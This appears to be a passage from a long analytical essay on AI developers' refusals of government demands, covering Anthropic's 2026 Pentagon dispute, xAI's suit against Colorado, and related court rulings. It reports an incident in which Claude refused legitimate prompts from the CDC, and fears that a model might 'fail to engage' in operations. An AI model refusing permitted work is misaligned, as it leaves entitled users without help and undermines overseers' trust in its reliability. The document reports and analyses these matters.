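Critics on both sides of the Pentagon dispute argued in 2026 that a company should not make these decisions. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the defence company Anduril, said they must stay "in the hands of the people" and that the alternative was a "corporatocracy", according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's position undemocratic because it added policies to those Congress had passed.

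Others had more sympathy for Anthropic but shared the concern. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the 79-page "constitution" that sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Abiri credits the company with resisting the government more forcefully than any other AI firm, but argues that the use of AI to pick bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The constitution couldn't settle the matter either, since Anthropic had said that it didn't necessarily apply to military versions. Abiri also doubts that voluntary principles survive commercial pressure, citing OpenAI, which spent years calling advertising a bad fit for trustworthy AI and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026.

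Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, adds that the rules for military AI shouldn't depend on the politics of whoever is defence secretary either. He thinks a company is entitled to refuse terms it dislikes and lose the business, but that the government will then buy unrestricted AI elsewhere, so only legislation can create lasting limits.

Amodei's reply to this kind of criticism was mainly about timing. He told CBS that Congress is "not the fastest moving body in the world" and that, for now, the companies see the technology first. He accepted that Congress should probably weigh in eventually, and according to Ma he acknowledged that private companies can't go on deciding these issues in the long term. This is a reasonable defence of acting before there is a rule, because a company that sells a product has to choose some terms for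 it, and would still be choosing them by default if it waited for a legislature.

Abiri anticipates the reply that someone has to decide, but objects that publishing its principles makes a company transparent without making it accountable to the people they affect. A company can also consult the public before a legislature acts. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model, and the resulting set overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The participants were considering general values, not technical evidence about danger. Cairns describes a proposal by Zeynep Pamuk that would suit technical disputes better. In her "science courts", a representative jury of citizens would hear experts argue against each other, question them, and then deliberate.

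The argument from missing institutions is much weaker against a mandate than against contract terms. Anthropic refused a department's demands on a question for which Congress hadn't set clear rules. When a legislature has passed the pathogen law, the institution exists and has decided. The developer can still say that nobody competent has examined the danger, if the legislature held no hearings on it and no agency can test the model. That would support refusing only until someone examines it, and the developer should help set up the examination.

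Even companies that defer to government in principle may keep some limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than governments. But he also pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He bases his refusal on a right that courts can interpret, so others can review it more easily than a refusal based on his company's own values.

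### What would make a safety-based refusal credible

Promising to be honest doesn't remove a developer's conflict of interest, but the developer can act in ways that would harm its own interests or be pointless if its safety claim were false.

The developer should publish its evidence, including how it classified unclear results and how it weighed a miss against a wrongful refusal. Otherwise outsiders can't separate its facts from its value judgments. Ideally it would have published its standard before the law passed, since a standard written afterwards can be tailored to the case, much as critics said of the WHO's new definition. Where evidence about pathogens is too dangerous to publish, the developer can publish its methods and overall results and show the rest to government specialists with clearance.

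Outside evaluators should then test the claim with their own methods, because their agreement means little if they share the developer's mistakes. They also need to be free to publish findings the developer dislikes. A government laboratory may not be neutral if it answers to the officials who wanted the law. An evaluator that both sides accept would be better, but finding one could take time.

A developer should refuse only what the evidence shows to be dangerous. If tests show danger in answers about making one family of viruses more transmissible, the developer should still answer other biology questions and comply with the rest of the law. A narrow refusal affects fewer honest users. It also discourages relabelling, because a company trying to escape the whole law would gain little from a narrow refusal.

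A company that refuses should do so openly. If it pretended to comply and secretly left a filter running, it might well prevent as much harm, but the legislature couldn't correct it if it was wrong, and researchers would mistake the blocked answers for a fault in the model. An open refusal also exposes the company to a fine, which is some evidence that it is sincere, though it may expect the good publicity to be worth more than the fine.

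Finally, the developer should say in advance what result would make it comply. For example, it might promise to supply the answers if two independent laboratories find that people with some biological training get no further with those answers than with a filtered model. Its claim is not testable if it can't name any such result. If the legislature reviews the results, accepts that the danger is real and keeps the law anyway, the developer can no longer say that the legislators missed something.

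Meeting all five conditions makes the developer's premises believable, but a well-documented danger can still be too small to justify breaking a law. Meeting the conditions also takes time, so a developer that discovers a serious danger the day before a law takes effect can reasonably withhold the answers first and invite evaluators the following week, provided that it says so at once.

### Which of these a value-based refusal could meet

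The company that objects to the law on abortion can easily refuse openly and narrowly. It can announce that its model won't call the state's position correct, while complying with the rest of the law, including any duty to describe that position accurately.

The company can also publish its reasons, some of which may rest on facts. If the official position relies on a false medical claim, outside doctors can say so, and the company can promise to reconsider if they find the claim true. This addresses only the factual part of its objection, and the moral disagreement will probably remain. The company could ask a panel of philosophers to judge that disagreement, but the panel's answer would depend heavily on who chose the members, and neither side would have much reason to accept it.

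The company would struggle most with being overruled. It could sincerely promise to change its mind if given a better argument, but only the company would decide whether an argument was better. If it promised instead to accept the public's judgement, it would have to comply immediately, because the legislature has already voted on the moral question. The pathogen developer, by contrast, can respect the vote and still ask legislators to look at something they hadn't seen.

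A refusal based on rights does better here. If the company argues that the law violates its freedom of speech or its users' freedom of conscience, a court can hear both sides, publish its reasons and overrule the company. Courts make mistakes about rights, and a company might have a sound moral claim that no court recognises. But the company would be submitting its objection to a judge it didn't choose, which it can't do if it objects only that the legislature holds the wrong values.

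## Two disputes of 2026: xAI against Colorado and Anthropic against the Pentagon

In the spring of 2026, two AI companies sued governments over how their models should behave. xAI sued Colorado over a statute, and Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how it responded when the company turned down a contract term. Both companies had lawyers and several motives, so their objections are harder to classify than those of the invented developers.

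### xAI and Colorado's anti-discrimination statute

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covers AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers must take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex or disability. Because the definition includes impact, it could cover a hiring tool that unintentionally rejects one group more often than another. But the statute doesn't count widening a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as algorithmic discrimination.

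The statute was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI sued Philip Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, arguing that the law would force its model to express the state's views. The US Justice Department intervened against Colorado on 24 April. Colorado holds that the law prevents real harm, such as someone losing a job or a flat because of a biased system.

Colorado then held off enforcing the statute, and its legislators took up a bill to replace it. Both steps make a ruling on xAI's main claim less likely, because federal courts avoid constitutional questions about a law that a state isn't enforcing and may replace.

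The statute doesn't dictate what Grok says about race. Of the invented laws, it most resembles the one on public housing, which built a contested view of fairness into how a model ranks applicants. xAI's complaint about carrying the state's views is stronger if a developer can comply only by retraining the whole model, which could also change answers that have nothing to do with jobs or loans. The statute also affects chatbots more directly, since one that only answers questions generally falls outside the main duties, but only if it operates under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

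Under the shared-values test, if xAI agreed with Colorado about fairness, it would have little to object to except the cost and the principle that a state shouldn't prescribe a model's views. Under the no-harm test, it would presumably still object if compliance hurt nobody. The refusal is therefore value-based or rights-based, and the legal claim is rights-based. One way to tell which it is would be to see whether xAI also sued over a law that required its model to express views the company shared.

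The Justice Department can hardly object to every government attempt to influence a model's values, since the same administration was then trying to write its own neutrality rule into GSA's contracts. It could fairly reply that a vendor can decline a federal contract but has to obey a statute.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, contains most of the undisputed facts in Anthropic's case. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The model's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

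These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Department asked the model to do. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

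Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act gives the government powers over private production for national defence.

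Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, nevertheless wrote to him on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

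### Which grounds Anthropic had

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was a safety-based refusal, because it rested on Amodei's claim that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them. Even if Anthropic had shared all of Hegseth's values, it would still have had reason to refuse, since a commander who wants to win doesn't want a weapon that picks the wrong target. If the model had stopped making such mistakes, the stated reason would no longer have applied.

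If the two sides had agreed on Claude's error rate and disagreed only about how many errors are tolerable in war, the objection would have been partly about values. The record doesn't suggest that they had agreed on the rate. The Department could have helped to settle that factual question, since it and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it for use.

Anthropic restricted surveillance for two reasons. Amodei argued that the law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible, and Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would remove the second reason. The first would still apply to a perfect model, and would probably become stronger, because a system that never makes mistakes can watch more people. That reason concerns the rights of the people under surveillance, so the refusal is mainly rights-based.

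Amodei presented both restrictions to the Department as technical advice, writing in January that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and not from second-guessing the military's expertise. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". In his public refusal, Amodei gave both kinds of reason, saying that some uses can undermine democratic values and that others are beyond what today's technology can do safely.

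The company's conduct is also ambiguous. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Moving to a supplier without Anthropic's limits would have done little to prevent unreliable weapons or mass surveillance, so the offer seems to fit an integrity objection better, where the company mainly wants to keep its own product out of such uses. But the offer also fits a company that thought its customer was entitled to buy elsewhere and didn't want to leave soldiers without a tool they relied on.

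### The argument from accountability

The government's main reply was that Anthropic had no business making these decisions, however good its reasons. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche of the Justice Department made the same point in a post that Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes, saying that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department. The argument can be set out like this:

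1. Voters choose the President and Congress and can remove them.
2. Congress limits what the military may do, courts enforce those limits, and the President commands within them.
3. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself, and voters can't remove the vendor.
4. Commanders have to know beforehand that their tools will work, and can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask a supplier for permission.
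5. So the military should rely only on AI whose supplier permits every lawful use.

Someone could accept all five steps of the argument and still think that both of the uses Anthropic prohibited are wrong. According to Fox News, the Pentagon's spokesman Sean Parnell said that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If another developer, with different politics, forbade the military to use its model to defend a particular ally, many of Anthropic's supporters would probably agree with Hegseth about private vetoes.

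The fourth step has some basis in the negotiations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The calls he described came from an offer to allow exceptions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Still, a general could fairly object to having to call a company during a missile attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

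The third step is weaker than it looks, because a supplier has something like a veto only if nobody else sells an adequate substitute. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Department from using Claude for two purposes, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors to choose from. The second step assumes the law already sets the limits, but on surveillance, Amodei argued that Congress hadn't yet considered what AI makes possible. If he was right, voters' representatives hadn't made the decision that Anthropic was supposedly taking from them.

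The conclusion also doesn't support everything the government did. It justifies buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it doesn't obviously justify telling private firms that they can't do unrelated business with the company. Rozenshtein, who thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His position is consistent, because somebody can want elected officials to decide and also want them to stay within the powers Congress gave them.

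### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Department had used two statutes. Judge Lin heard the challenges to the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 26 March she suspended all three with a preliminary injunction, which holds until a court decides the case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation. It weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military AI during an active conflict.

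| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Whether a good motive helps the company | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Whether the company had fair notice | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

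The government originally feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. By the summer it no longer claimed to have any evidence that this was possible. Judge Lin found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model doesn't change and that Anthropic can't reach it or shut it down. The government still worried that the company might build unwanted behaviour into a future model. Lin pointed out that the Department tests every model before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

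The appeals court thought the remaining worry was enough to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

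Judge Lin's order describes one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested bad faith. The incident did not involve surveillance or weapons. It shows how a developer's ordinary restrictions can get in the way of an honest user and later count against the developer.

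The central legal question was what FASCSA means by a supply chain risk, the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the statute concerns hostile acts. The majority replied that "manipulate" needn't imply bad intent and that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it. According to the conservative news site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas had no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions". Those intentions didn't matter because, in the majority's words, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

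On that reading, whether a company refuses on grounds of safety or of values does not affect whether it falls within the definition. A developer that trained its model to refuse surveillance work out of concern for privacy would be in the same position as one that did so out of dislike for the President. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help make nerve agents would apparently be in that position too, since the court lists restrictions on chemical and biological weapons among those Anthropic builds in. The Secretary must still find that excluding the company is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The company's reasons could matter to those two findings, because a restriction that protects soldiers from a faulty weapon is hard to describe as a threat to them.

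Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk reports that she thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

Her reading of the words seems more natural to a non-lawyer. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malice, and if it just means arranging or controlling a product, every software company does it. The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA although section 3252 already said "an adversary", so Congress may well have wanted a broader rule. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when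 Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

The two courts also disagreed about whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Both accepted that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, covers Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. The majority looked at the timing, noting that Anthropic had campaigned for limits for years while the Department kept buying from it, and that trouble came only when the company turned down the term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage.

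Judge Lin answered that the restrictions had also been in the contract all along, and that the Department had praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work during that time. The refusal and the public statement about it came on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one the Department was reacting to. The Department's own memorandum is better evidence. In it, the Department wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This supports Judge Lin's finding that speech was a substantial motive, though it also gives the majority a reason unrelated to speech. She was also judging bans that covered every federal agency and contractors' private business, which are much harder to explain as a dispute about one contract term.

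Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that Anthropic remains excluded from defence work despite winning in California, because the FASCSA designation is enough on its own.

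### What compelled-speech law protects

The First Amendment also stops the government from making people say things. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The question for AI is whether the same rule protects a company that doesn't want its model to express the state's values.

The most helpful precedent for such a company also came from Colorado. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the website designer Lorie Smith wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The state's anti-discrimination law would have required her to make those too. The Supreme Court ruled for her 6–3. Both sides had agreed that her websites would be expressive, and the majority held that the state couldn't make her create speech she disagreed with. The dissenters thought the law regulated whom a business must serve,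 not its opinions.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that choosing and arranging posts for a main feed is expressive, and that Texas couldn't override those choices to get a better balance of views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if a platform left the decisions to an AI system.

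Under these cases, a developer would have a strong claim against the hypothetical law requiring models to call the state's position on abortion correct. The state would probably reply that nobody takes a chatbot's answers for the company's own opinions. That reply is weaker against a developer that has deliberately trained its model to hold certain values and published them, because its choices look more like an editor's. Anthropic has done this with Claude's constitution. In the D.C. Circuit, the same training was evidence that the company manipulates its product.

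xAI's claim is harder. Denying someone a loan isn't speech, and in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Court gave the example of an employer who must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign because a law forbids racial discrimination in hiring. Colorado can say that its statute works in the same way. xAI would do better by attacking the parts that affect what a chatbot says, including the condition that chatbots operate under a policy against harmful content.

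The pathogen developer has a much weaker case. No clause of the Constitution forbids dangerous laws. A company that challenges an ordinary economic regulation as irrational generally loses if lawmakers could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose. The hope of faster vaccine research would easily meet that test. The developer could be right about the danger and still lose, because courts leave that judgement to the legislature.

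The developer might instead argue that the pathogen law compels speech, since its filter, like a platform's rules, decides what its product won't carry. This could succeed, because biological instructions are information and the Court often treats information as speech. But the argument is strongest if the developer describes its filter as an expression of its values. If it says, truthfully, that it doesn't object to the content and only fears what attackers will do with it, the state can more easily reply that the law regulates what a product does. A company with a real safety objection therefore has a legal reason to present it as a moral one, though in public debate it is tempted to do the reverse.

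US law therefore seems to protect a refusal over values better than a refusal over safety, at least against statutes about what a model says. This only partly reverses the usual moral ranking, because Lorie Smith's legal protection doesn't depend on whether her view of marriage is right. A designer with the opposite view would have the same protection. The winning claim is that the state may not dictate anyone's speech, which is a rights-based ground. A developer that could argue only that the legislature had chosen the wrong values would also lose in court.

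The reversal also makes some sense. Judges can't run experiments and have little reason to trust their own view of an epidemic over a legislature's, but they can tell whether a law forces someone to say something. Their reluctance to judge the danger reflects what courts do well, and doesn't show that the danger is unimportant or that the developer is wrong to worry about it.

These protections are weaker when the government is the customer, because it can usually decide what it buys. Judge Lin accepted that the Department was free to choose another AI vendor. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make groups that received money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme being funded. A contract that dictated the values of every model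 a vendor sells might fail for the same reason. The Pentagon wanted control only over its own use of Claude, so the case wouldn't have helped Anthropic much. Judge Lin protected the company's freedom to criticise the Department without punishment, but she didn't hold that the Department had to buy Claude with the restrictions attached.

### What neither company did

Neither company disobeyed a statute in force. xAI sued before Colorado's law took effect. Anthropic turned down a contract term, offered to help its customer leave, and challenged the designations in court. Anthropic therefore needed less justification than it would for refusing to obey the pathogen law, because it didn't have to show that a democratic law had lost its authority or that a danger outweighed the duty to obey it.

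This also limits the accountability argument, which is strongest where an elected legislature has voted on the question. Here it rested on a department's policy. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, and the courts had agreed that it allowed him to demand Claude without restrictions, Anthropic would have faced an order backed by an Act of Congress and would have had to comply, sue or openly refuse. He excluded the company instead, so nobody found out which it would have done.

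The cases also don't show how a court would treat a developer that breaks a valid mandate and offers good evidence of danger as its excuse. The closest is the D.C. Circuit's ruling, in which the company's reasons made no difference even though it had broken no law.
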